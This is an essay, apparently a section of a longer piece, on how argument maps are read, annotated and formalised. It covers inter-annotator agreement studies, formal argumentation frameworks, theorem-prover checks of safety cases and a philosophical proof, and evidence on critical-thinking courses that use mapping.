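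How charitably to read an argument depends on what the reader wants to find out. A resident deciding whether the junction is safer should consider the best available argument, whoever thought of it. An auditor deciding whether to trust the council's next evaluation should not credit the council with a check for regression to the mean that it never made. One map can serve both if it marks the reader's additions, as the brackets around [a] do, though asking the council would be better still.

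### Whether people draw the same map

Researchers in argument mining write software to find arguments in text. They need maps made by people to train and test it, so they measure how much different people agree when they mark up the same text.

Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, gave three annotators 80 English essays from an online forum and 31 pages of guidelines. The annotators marked each essay's main claim, its other claims and its premises, and linked each premise to whatever it supported or attacked. They did not have to separate linked from convergent support because, according to Stab and Gurevych, the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts.

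The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. The annotators agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a sentence contained a claim, but most sentences contained none. People who marked sentences at random, but equally often, would have agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.889 − 0.696) ÷ (1 − 0.696) ≈ 0.63. Correcting for chance lowers the figure even more for attacks. The annotators agreed on 99.6% of the pairs of statements, but kappa was only 0.74 because hardly any pair was an attack.

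Krippendorff's alpha works similarly. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A "unitised" version also counts disagreements about where a passage begins and ends.

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, studied messier material, namely comments, forum posts, blog posts and news articles on disputes about education, such as homeschooling. Three annotators used a version of Toulmin's model that left out the warrant and qualifier, because writers hardly ever stated either in a trial on 40 documents, and added "refutation" for an author's reply to an objection. The annotators labelled 340 documents, and the agreement figures come from the last batch of 112.

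The table also includes three other results. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) had three annotators. So did *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), whose annotators were experts in European Union politics. Pastor and Oostdijk had five people look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, with at least three annotating each tweet.

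| Texts | What the annotators marked | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum essays | Claims and premises | Unitised alpha | 0.77 |
| Forum essays | Support between statements | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |
| School essays | Parts of the argument | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 |
| School essays | Support and attack | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 |
| Web comments and forum posts | Parts of the adapted Toulmin model | Unitised alpha | 0.60 |
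| Blog posts and news articles | Parts of the adapted Toulmin model | Unitised alpha | 0.09 |
| Parliamentary debates | Support, attack or neither | Cohen's kappa, for pairs of annotators | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| Tweets | Whether a premise or conclusion is missing | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks and statistics differ, and the 0.09 comes from only 16 documents. But people seem to agree less about the links in a map than about the statements being linked. In the school essays, agreement was much lower for links than for parts, partly because disagreements about the parts carried over to the links. In the forum essays, when one annotator marked one statement as supporting another, a second annotator marked the same support only about 60% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether the two statements were connected at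 all.

Habernal and Gurevych examined why their annotators disagreed. Some treated a long passage as one reason and others split it into two. They also disagreed about rhetorical questions and about replies to objections, which could equally count as further premises. When one annotator marked words as a refutation, another did so only 13% of the time. In the annotated texts, 48% of the main claims were unstated, so the annotators had to infer them.

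Agreement is harder to measure when people have to write the missing premises themselves. In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) gave three annotators 500 pairs of claims and asked them to write premises leading from one claim to the other. Each pair joined a sentence from an online debate to a standard claim that earlier annotators had matched with it. The three annotators wrote 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per pair on average, and their answers shared only 32% of their words.

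One debater wrote that a drug would bring a few hours of joy, then paranoia, and then World War III. The matching claim was that legalising marijuana causes crime. One annotator connected the two with six premises, among them that paranoia causes war and that aggression is a crime. Another used a single premise, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. Word overlap is a crude measure, since two people can express the same premise in different words. The annotators also had almost no instructions. But Boltužić and Šnajder accept that no annotator could recover the premises the debaters had in mind.

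Pastor and Oostdijk also had two validators check reconstructions that others had written. The validators agreed with the original annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another, since choosing among existing answers is easier than writing one. Reviewers of a finished argument map may therefore accept its reading of a text even though they would have drawn a different map.

### Language models doing the same work

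By 2016, software could find the parts of arguments in essays almost as well as people could. A program by Stab and Gurevych scored a macro F1 of 0.87, against 0.89 for people. The task is still difficult for recent language models in less controlled tests. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that its system was much better at classifying and linking statements when someone had already marked where each one began and ended. Its strict scoring counted a statement as found only if its boundaries exactly matched the human ones, and people disagree about boundaries too.

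*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2 on two collections of labelled arguments. OpenAI's models did better than Llama and DeepSeek, but the study leaves open how closely language models can match human judgements about which statements support which.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, trained several models to detect missing premises in their tweet dataset. F1 stayed near 0.67 regardless of how much data they used or which features they added. The models reliably recognised tweets with nothing missing but were rarely confident about the others. These were small text classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

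A higher score would also be hard to interpret, because when annotators agree only moderately, a model's departure from the majority label may reflect another defensible reading. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore built a model that predicts how the annotators' votes will split. It captured the annotators' disagreement better, with no loss in F1. A reviewer could use these predictions to find sentences that need rewriting.

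Arguments written by language models may be easier to map than those written by people. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) analyses a collection in which models, mostly from the GPT-5 family, wrote more than half of the arguments. On average, about 41% of the premises in the reconstructions were unstated, and the share was lower for arguments written by models than for those written by people.

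### Ways to limit the readings

The simplest remedy is to attach a term's definition to every box that uses it, as the context element in Goal Structuring Notation allows. If "injury crash" were defined as "a crash after which police recorded any injury, however slight", the council's figure of 12 would plainly be wrong. But this helps only with terms that somebody thinks to define.

A controlled vocabulary fixes the terms for a whole field. In *The Use of Controlled Vocabularies and Structured Expressions*, Attwood, Conmy and Kelly found inconsistent terms, vague terms and claims of unclear scope in assurance cases, and they recommend a controlled vocabulary for them. Less than a tenth of the main guidance on Goal Structuring Notation dealt with language. In their vocabulary, a formal definition may use only terms that the vocabulary also defines, and diagrams show how the terms relate.

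When a manufacturer wants to reuse industrial software in an aircraft, it matters what each standard's levels apply to. The industrial standard has "safety integrity levels" and the aviation standard has "design assurance levels". Both grade how critical something is, but a safety integrity level belongs to a safety function, while a design assurance level belongs to a software system or component. A claim about one, even at the top level, therefore does not establish a claim about the other, and the manufacturer may need more evidence.

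Attwood and colleagues also provide sentence templates, such as one stating that a certain measure adequately mitigates a certain fault. In an example about an invented braking system, the measure is "range detection" and the fault is "ABS processor calculation bug". The vocabulary defines faults and measures and includes the relation "mitigates", but the writer has to add "adequately" by hand, so the word a reviewer is most likely to dispute here is as vague as before. Attwood and colleagues admit that they still need a way to handle such subjective terms.

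Attempto Controlled English restricts grammar as well, so that a program can translate each sentence into logic. Its rules give every sentence exactly one interpretation. For example, a phrase beginning with "with" always goes with the verb, so "The officer photographed a cyclist with a camera" means that the officer used the camera. A reader who doesn't know the rule may still think the cyclist had the camera.

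Argument schemes help with steps more than with words. A scheme is a template for a common kind of argument, and the philosopher Douglas Walton pairs each one with critical questions that a reviewer should ask. In the scheme for expert opinion, an expert in some field asserts a claim in that field, so the claim is presumably true. The questions are roughly these:

- How credible is the expert?
- Is the claim in the expert's own field?
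- What exactly did the expert say?
- Is the expert personally trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the opinion rest on evidence?

If the council supported S4 only with a statistician's word, asking whether the statistician is trustworthy should reveal that the council pays them. The step from fewer crashes to a successful roundabout fits another scheme, argument from correlation to cause. One of that scheme's questions is whether a third factor could have reduced the crashes, which might lead a reviewer to consider the lower speed limit.

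Schemes have gaps and overlaps. Habernal and Gurevych report that when Walton applied fourteen schemes to real political arguments, 37.1% of the arguments fitted none of them. Pastor and Oostdijk made their annotators fit each reconstruction to a recognisable scheme, yet agreement on whether anything was missing was still only 0.52. In one of their examples, somebody refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have children, and the unstated premise is that the vaccine causes infertility. They call this an argument from sign in one paper and an argument from negative consequences in another. They supply the same missing premise in both, so a reviewer may not need to settle on a scheme to benefit from its questions.

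### The case for ordinary language

The people who must judge a claim are often not specialists. Residents and councillors can read "the roundabout reduced injury crashes" without training and respond in the same language. If the council stated its case in a notation that only engineers understood, residents would have to trust someone's translation.

Ordinary language can also express claims that have no exact vocabulary, such as that a warning was adequate or that the junction frightens people who cross it with a pram. The council could instead measure how long people wait at the kerb, but that is a different question from whether the junction frightens them.

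A closed vocabulary also limits what a critic can say. Suppose the council drew up a list of approved terms that covered crashes, traffic and police records but not speed limits. A resident who knew that the speed limit had changed could not enter that objection on the map until somebody added the term. If the map used ordinary English, the resident could enter it immediately.

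## Formal notation: what it can check and what it cannot

Formalisation rewrites an argument in a symbolic language so that a machine can check its steps. A proof checker cannot process a map written in ordinary English, but a resident can object to one without learning a notation. How much formalisation helps depends on which kinds of mistake people make in arguments.

### Three questions about formality

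People call an argument "formal" for different reasons. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* separates three questions: whether the notation has fixed rules about which elements may connect to which, whether the claims are in words or symbols, and whether the steps are deductive or inductive. In a deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive step they only make it likely.

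Whether an argument is deductive doesn't depend on whether it is written in formal notation. "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" is deductive, although it is in plain English. One research group wrote claims about organ transplants in symbols but used a logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

| | Fixed syntax | Claims | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's report | No | Words | Mostly inductive |
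| The council's argument map | Loosely | Words | Mostly inductive |
| Goal Structuring Notation | Yes | Words | Mostly inductive |
| Assurance 2.0 | Yes | Words | Deductive where possible |
| A proof for a proof checker | Yes | Symbols | Deductive |

Making a step deductive, as natural-language deductivism requires, only moves the doubt into a premise such as "we found every hazard".

### Computing over the arrows

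An intermediate option keeps the sentences in their boxes and gives the machine only the arrows. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced the best-known version, the abstract argumentation framework. It is a pair:

AF = (AR, attacks)

AR is a set of arguments, and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs showing which argument attacks which. The notation represents each argument as a single point, without its premises or conclusion.

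A set of arguments S defends an argument if, for each of the argument's attackers, S contains an argument that attacks that attacker. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S, and it contains the arguments that a cautious reader should accept. When there are finitely many arguments, a computer can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes.

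Suppose the debate about the junction has three arguments:

- A: Injury crashes fell, because police recorded 12 instead of 24.
- B: The police changed their recording rule, so their figures do not show a fall.
- C: Hospital records, which do not depend on the police, show the same fall.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The calculation is then:

- F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no attacker
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C defeats A's only attacker
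- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the calculation stops

The grounded extension is {A, C}. Without C, it would be {B}. If someone adds an argument D, that the hospital stopped treating minor injuries during the same years, D attacks C and the extension becomes {B, D}. A person can work this out for four arguments, and a program can recompute it after every change to a map with hundreds.

The calculation does not always settle a dispute. In an old example that Dung uses, Richard Nixon was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that do not attack each other and that defend all their members. This example has two, one for each view of Nixon.

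### What the arrows leave out

B is not in the grounded extension {A, C}, but its premise, that the police changed their rule, may well be true. The hospital records show only that the change does not explain the fall. Someone who read the rejection of B as "the rule did not change" might keep trusting the council's reports on the speed camera and the school crossing, which rely on the same police practice. The framework does not represent B's premise, so it cannot show whether the premise is false or is true but fails to explain the fall.

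The framework also has no place for support. Hospital records are evidence that crashes fell, whether or not anyone has questioned the police figures. But if B had never come up, A would be in the grounded extension with or without C. *Arguing with Doubt* (Müller, 2024) cites a study of six collections of debates in which 62% of the relations between claims were inferences, 23% were restatements and 15% were conflicts. Many of those inferences presumably occur inside a single argument, so the framework does not lose all of them. Researchers have added support arrows to Dung's attacks but have not agreed on how to calculate with them. *Abstract Argumentation with Subargument Relations* (Liao, 2026) objects that such arrows do not capture the relation between an argument and a smaller argument within it.

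Most rules for these frameworks require a reader to accept any argument that nobody has attacked. C therefore counts in full even if no one has seen the hospital records. Müller proposes a framework in which a reader may doubt an argument without having a counter-argument, as people do in ordinary discussion.

Someone also has to draw the arrows, and it is easy to leave one out. Prakken and de Winter's *Abstraction in Argumentation* discusses an example from other researchers in which Tom proposes a hike. Ben says the clouds mean rain, so they should cancel. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says they are not mist but won't grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead. In the original graph, Dan attacks Tom's reply, the reply attacks Ben, and Ben attacks the proposal. There is no arrow between Dan's argument and Ben's, so the grounded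 extension contains both and supports going and cancelling at once.

Those researchers concluded that Dung's framework needs support arrows. Prakken and de Winter think the mistake was in the diagram, which has no arrow between Dan and Ben even though they disagree about rain. When they wrote out each argument's premises and rules and used them to work out the attacks, the contradiction disappeared. The result left open whether to go, which seems right because nobody had established what the clouds were.

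### Rushby's case for formal proof

Writing premises and rules in symbols also lets a machine check whether each conclusion follows. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, recommends this for parts of assurance cases. He starts by asking how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice if a sound safety case were changed slightly so that it was no longer sound. A real case is enormous, but its logic is simple, so an automatic theorem prover is well suited to checking it.

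Rushby does not want to formalise everything. Whether engineers have found all the hazards is a matter for experts, and the aim is to save their time for questions of that kind. The illustration is Holloway's control system with three hazards. In simplified notation, part of it reads:

```
reviewed(hazard_report)  →  hazards(system) = {H1, H2, H3}
handled(every hazard in hazards(system))  →  safe(system)
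```

Words such as "safe" and "hazards" have only the meaning that the formulas give them in the prover. A reviewer who has read the hazard report and finds it good enough adds "reviewed(hazard_report)" as an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof. Until then, the prover cannot use the list of hazards. The verification system PVS can check the whole example in seconds and list every human judgement that the conclusion depends on.

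That list may be more useful to a reviewer than the proof. In the Nimrod case, it would have shown that no conclusion about the aircraft's safety followed until someone had signed off hazard H73, but it would not have stopped anyone from signing without reading, as QinetiQ did.

Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, separates "logic doubt", about whether the conclusion follows, from "epistemic doubt", about whether the premises are true and complete. A prover can remove only logic doubt. But formalising Holloway's prose version of the argument also showed that its last paragraph, on how the developers wrote the software, did not connect to the rest. Rushby supposes that the hazard analysis assumed a low rate of software failure and that the paragraph was there to justify that assumption.

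In the same paper, Rushby attaches a switch to each premise. A premise p becomes "if there is no defeater for p, then p". All the switches start in the "no defeater" position, and a reviewer can flip one to see which conclusions fail. The council's step might read:

S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3 ∧ S4 ∧ ¬D → R

Here R is the top claim and D is the switch for the step. If a resident who knows about the lower speed limit flips D, R no longer follows. The prover cannot determine whether the speed limit matters, but it can immediately show what else depended on R, which is useful when the argument is thousands of pages long.

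### Graydon's reply

Graydon objected that nobody had shown that assurance arguments contain the mistakes a prover can find. Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety and security arguments and selected twenty papers. Eleven would put some or all of the content into symbols, and four would formalise the syntax but leave the sentences in words. Six stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None of the twenty gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem that formalisation could solve. Only Rushby openly treated the benefit as a hypothesis, and he had already called for experiments to test it.

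Graydon shows the limits of a checker with a short program in the language Prolog. In English, its premises are:

- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is next to a river.
- If one thing is an example of a second, and the second is next to a third, then the first is next to the third.

The program correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. But the Desert Bank keeps money, and the second premise is about the side of a river. Each premise is true in the sense its author intended. The program cannot detect the change in meaning because it uses one symbol for both senses of "bank".

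A checker also cannot detect a bad rule. For example, an author could write that if engineers have reviewed a program's code and it has passed its tests, then it will meet its deadlines. Those facts do not show how fast the program runs, but the conclusion follows from the rule, so the checker accepts the proof. Experts can also make mistakes when they formalise a notation. Two of the twenty papers gave a formal rule that one goal in Goal Structuring Notation cannot connect directly to another, although the notation allows it.

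Graydon also doubts that experts could review the informal parts alone and leave the rest to a machine. For example, a measurement of a program's running time may rest on the assumption that nothing interrupts the program. Whether that assumption matters depends on how the argument uses the measurement, so the reviewer has to read the formal part too.

Graydon's main concerns about formalisation are the extra effort and whether readers can follow the result. In three of the proposals, authors wrote the argument in words and then had to translate it. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors also need to learn from a safety argument how the system controls its risks, and many of them have never studied symbolic logic. In one project, some industrial partners saw no use in the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal one. Formalisation could make a system less safe if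 the harder reading causes more mistakes than the checker finds.

Graydon had no measurements of these drawbacks and proposed experiments to get them. In one, volunteers would read either a formal or an informal version of the same argument, and researchers would compare the two groups' speed and comprehension.

### Fallacies in three real safety arguments

The best evidence on what goes wrong in practice comes from a 2006 study by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people could analyse without specialist knowledge:

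- a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, set out in nine pages of Goal Structuring Notation
- a proposal to store radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, set out in 22 pages of bulleted prose
- a preliminary study of air traffic management for the whole of European airspace, of which they used two pages of diagrams

Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked any faulty reasoning. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

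| Fallacy | Aircraft separation | Waste storage | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty inductive generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
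| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

An argument about flight crew training is an example of using the wrong reasons. Its claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the training was well designed, but only one of its four premises was about such evidence. The other three were that the authors had specified various parts of the training. The fallacies of composition were in the airspace study, which argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be, without considering what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

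Both reviewers found the waste-storage argument the most convincing of the three, and it was the only one they read as prose. Holloway, who took part in the study, later used it to defend the use of text. Even so, the argument included no evidence for its claim that its treatment of uncertainty was conservative.

The reviewers often flagged different things. On aircraft separation, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only 4 of these were the same. Each found two misleading uses of language there, with no overlap. Across all three arguments, both reviewers flagged only 8 of the 45 fallacies. These counts somewhat exaggerate their disagreement, because 15 of the 16 cases of wrong reasons involved the same inference, which the argument repeated. One reviewer marked it every time, and the other stopped after the first few. Counting that inference once would leave about 31 separate mistakes.

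Rushby cites the disagreement as a sign that human review is unreliable. Another paper in Graydon's survey cites the study as proof that "logical fallacies" are common and that formalisation would catch them. Graydon replies that none of the seven kinds is strictly a formal fallacy, which is an error that remains visible after you replace every word with a meaningless symbol. For example, no theorem prover can determine from the symbols whether two regions of airspace affect each other.

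The reply is fair, but the study is weak evidence about how often people make formal errors. Whether a step contains one can depend on whether its author meant it as a deduction. For example, "If the roundabout reduced crashes, recorded crashes would fall; they fell; so the roundabout reduced crashes" is invalid as a deduction because it affirms the consequent. It still gives some reason to believe the conclusion if it is meant as an inductive argument. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so they contain few steps where a formal error could occur. Graydon adds that nobody knows how well human reviewers spot formal fallacies.

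Translation might also have exposed some of the 45 fallacies before any machine checked the result. To infer that a training programme is well designed from the fact that it has been specified, an author would have to write down a rule connecting the two. The author might then notice that the rule is false, although an author in a hurry would write it down anyway.

### A philosophical argument in a proof assistant

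Philosophical arguments are better suited to formal notation because philosophers often intend their conclusions to follow deductively. In *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised an argument by the philosopher E. J. Lowe for the existence of God. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which checks proofs and can search for parts of them. They aimed to show that computers may help people understand arguments as well as verify them.

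Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory LoweOntologicalArgument_1*, a file of their code, describes the argument's structure as typical of philosophy. It has eight premises, here in slightly different words:

- L1: God is by definition a necessary concrete being.
- L2: There are necessary abstract beings.
- L3: Every abstract being is dependent.
- L4: Every dependent being depends for its existence on an independent one.
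- L5: No contingent being can explain why a necessary being exists.
- L6: The existence of every dependent being needs to be explained.
- L7: No dependent being can explain its own existence.
- L8: Only the beings on which a dependent being depends can explain its existence.

The conclusion is that a necessary concrete being exists. A necessary being exists in every possible world, where a possible world is a way things could have been. A contingent being exists in some possible worlds but not all. An abstract being is one that is not concrete. Numbers are the usual example of necessary abstract beings.

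*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) reports the results of the first attempt. The software found the premises consistent and proved some intermediate conclusions. For example, L2, L3 and L4 are enough to show that every possible world contains something concrete. But the final conclusion did not follow from the premises. The software produced a countermodel, a small imaginary situation with three beings and two possible worlds, in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

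In the countermodel, something that is abstract in one world is concrete in the other. Most people who think of numbers as abstract would say that a number could not have been concrete. They are assuming that whatever is abstract is abstract in every possible world, a premise that is not on Lowe's list.

The countermodel must also contain a circle of explanations. By L3 and L6, a necessary abstract being needs an explanation, and by L5 only a necessary being can provide it. L7 prevents a being from explaining itself, so the explanation must come from another necessary being. If no necessary being is concrete, that other being is abstract and needs an explanation too, and no premise prevents the two from explaining each other. If explanations could not run in circles or go back forever, the chain would have to end in a necessary being that is not abstract, and Lowe's conclusion would follow.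 Readers who find the original argument convincing may be assuming this restriction on explanations without noticing.

The translation adds another hidden premise. In L6, the existence of a dependent being "needs to be explained", but in the formula, something does explain it. A philosopher could accept the sentence and reject the formula, arguing that some things need an explanation but have none. The software can't detect this difference because it is given only the formula.

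Fuenmayor and Benzmüller revised the premises, the definitions and the logic over seven rounds, until they had the version they judged most adequate. People still had to produce the first rough translation and think of better formulas and missing premises. Which arguments are valid also depends on the choice of logic, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose S5, a modal logic in which anything possible is necessarily possible.

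Their method follows the principle of charity, since it assumes that the author's conclusion follows and rejects translations on which it does not. This is a good way to find out what Lowe would need to assume, but it is a poor test of Lowe's reasoning, for the reason Govier gave against adding premises until an argument becomes valid.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that theorem provers also helped find and fix minor problems in Alan Gewirth's argument for a refined version of the golden rule. According to *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020), real-life debates seem to leave out even more premises than philosophical arguments do, so a council's report might take more work to formalize than a proof of God's existence.

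### When formalisation becomes cheap

Formalisation has traditionally been slow even in mathematics, where every step is meant to be deductive. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, after about six years of work.

Graydon notes that theorem provers have found subtle flaws in Rushby's proofs, so machine checking can catch mistakes that experts miss. It also lets a reader who trusts the proof checker read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. But "acceptably safe" has no agreed definition, as "finite group" does in mathematics, and the council's premises are about police work and traffic, so most of the checking would remain even after a proof.

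*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) formalises less of each claim. The person writing an assurance case labels each box with an object, a property and an environment. "The drone's software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" contains all three. A program turns these labels and the structure of the case into logical rules, and a solver looks for problems such as claims that contradict each other. The full sentences remain for human readers.

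To illustrate the kinds of gap they want to find, Murugesan and colleagues use a case meant to persuade a father that a student called Tim is a safe driver. One claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial mentions a minor one that is missing from the official record. The case also doesn't mention the condition of Tim's car. If the labels record both the claim and the accident, a solver can find the contradiction. It can report the missing claim about the car only if somebody has given it a rule that a safe journey needs a safe car.

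Language models could already suggest some of the labels in 2024, though Murugesan and colleagues called this support limited. Today's models are much stronger, and an author might now get a full translation of an argument with very little work. That would largely answer Graydon's objection about effort. It would also be practical to compare several translations of the same argument. If the conclusion follows in one but not another, the original wording probably has two readings, and a reviewer can ask the author which one they meant.

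However, when translation into formal notation takes little effort, it is easier to make a proof valid by adding a premise that is false or restates the conclusion. A system that has to produce a valid proof can always do this, so someone has to read the axioms and decide whether each is true and whether its symbols mean what the original claim meant.

The logicians Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda offer two tests for the second question, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller adopt. A good formula should not make bad arguments valid, and it should make as many good arguments valid as possible. Suppose a language model translates S2, "recording practice did not change", into a formula stating that the written reporting rules were the same in both periods. A reader would expect to infer from S2 that officers recorded the same share of minor crashes as before. The formula does not support that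 inference, because officers can stop attending minor crashes under the same rules. A police officer who cannot read logic could point this out if somebody first translated the formula back into a sentence.

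## Whether maps help people reason and find errors

Argument maps might help a council in three ways. Staff who take a course in mapping might reason better in general. Residents might understand the roundabout argument better from a map than from the council's report. A reviewer might notice a mistake in the argument, such as the missing sub-claim about the speed limit. One benefit doesn't guarantee another, since a reader could memorise every box on a map without noticing that one of them is false. Most of the research is about courses, and there is least evidence on whether maps help people catch mistakes, which matters most to a reviewer.

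### Courses in argument mapping

Researchers usually test students before and after a course and report the standardised gain:

gain = (average score after − average score before) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the students' scores vary. If a class's average rises from 18 to 21 and the standard deviation is 4, the gain is 0.75 standard deviations. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average student now does as well as someone who would have beaten about 77% of the class at the start. By a common rule of thumb, a gain of about 0.2 is small, one of 0.5 is medium and one of 0.8 is large.

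Standardising lets researchers combine results from tests with different scales, but the result then depends on how much the class's marks vary. A rise of ten marks is a gain of 5 standard deviations in a class with a standard deviation of 2 marks, and a gain of 4 in a class where it is 2.5.

The best-known results come from the University of Melbourne, where Tim van Gelder and colleagues began teaching critical thinking through mapping in the late 1990s. Students practised with the Reason!Able software for a 12-week semester and took the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end. The better of their two results counted for 5% of their mark, to motivate them to try. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that scores rose by about a fifth, a standardised gain of around 0.87.

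Philosophers at Monash University doubted such results and agreed to compare their own course with Melbourne's on the same test. Melbourne's students improved far more. Charles Twardy, one of the sceptics, suspected that this was because the method's inventor, van Gelder, was teaching it. To find out, Twardy took over van Gelder's lectures, though he had little teaching experience and, by his own account, had a poor first half of the semester. Twardy reports in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that the class of about 135 still gained 0.72, against roughly 0.8 under van Gelder. This is some evidence that the method works without its inventor, though van Gelder had written the course materials and still taught two of the nine discussion groups.

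Twardy also argues that the students had not simply practised for the test. In the course exercises, they mapped passages of prose, while a typical test question required them to work out what must be true from a few facts, such as who eats out when Mark is late for dinner.

Monash later tried argument mapping in a 2004 course, which Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009) describe in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*. Students mapped arguments for about half an hour in each weekly class, and a program told them immediately whether they had identified each premise correctly. The gain was 0.45, which Butchart and colleagues call modest but encouraging.

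Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, combined 119 findings from 52 studies that compared university students' scores before and after teaching. To make up for differences between classes, Álvarez Ortiz estimated one standard deviation for each test and used it for every class that took the test.

| Teaching | Findings | Average gain per semester |
|---|---|---|
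| Critical thinking with argument mapping | 10 | 0.68 |
| Critical thinking without mapping, in philosophy departments | 16 | 0.34 |
| Critical thinking, in other departments | 5 | 0.40 |
| Other subjects with some critical thinking | 27 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy without critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 |
| Other subjects without critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 |

Seven of the ten mapping findings appear to come from courses with a lot of mapping practice, and these seven averaged 0.78. Van Gelder supervised the thesis, and his team had already collected much of the data. His later estimate, from 26 studies in Australia, Europe and the United States, was about 0.7.

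### Whether the maps or the practice caused the gain

Students improve a little over a semester whatever they study, so part of the 0.7 is not due to mapping. Van Gelder subtracts 0.11 for this, which leaves about 0.6. He compares the result with an average of 0.34 for teaching critical thinking at university, from a 2008 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues. A larger meta-analysis by Abrami's group in 2015 covered learners from primary school to adulthood and found an average of 0.30, according to Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a service at the Technical University of Munich that summarises research on teaching.

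These averages are not quite comparable, because Abrami's figures include studies with control groups. In those studies, the effect is the taught students' advantage over the control group, which excludes the improvement students would have made anyway. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports the 2015 results by type of study. The average was 0.39 when researchers tested a single group before and after, 0.33 when they compared groups without random assignment, and 0.30 in true experiments. The difference between 0.39 and 0.30 is about what van Gelder subtracted, so the type of study probably doesn't explain why mapping courses did better. The table from Álvarez Ortiz supports this, since every study in it tested students before and after, and students in courses with maps still gained twice as much as those in philosophy departments' courses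 without them.

However, the courses differed in more than their use of maps. Some had more enthusiastic teachers, stronger students, smaller classes or more homework. Random assignment would even out the differences between students, but van Gelder wrote in 2015 that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing mapping with another way of teaching critical thinking. Universities find it hard to assign students at random to two versions of a course, and to make those versions differ only in their use of maps.

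Practice is the most likely rival explanation. In van Gelder's data, the 15 studies in which mapping was the main activity and students had plenty of homework averaged 0.85. Mapping may have caused those gains, or students may get better at analysing arguments when they spend more hours on it, whatever method they use.

In a reply to failed replications, van Gelder wrote that the Melbourne method has two crucial ingredients, a lot of practice and mapping software, and that people who try to repeat it usually leave out the practice. On this account, maps make practice more useful but can't replace it. The lower gain at Monash, from half an hour of practice a week, fits this explanation.

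The reply is reasonable, since a test of a method should include all of it, but it weakens the case for maps in particular. If practice is the more important ingredient, as van Gelder says, the gains at Melbourne are mainly evidence for practice. The reply could also excuse any disappointing result unless the number of hours needed is set beforehand. A fair test would give two groups the same amount of practice and feedback, with only one group using maps.

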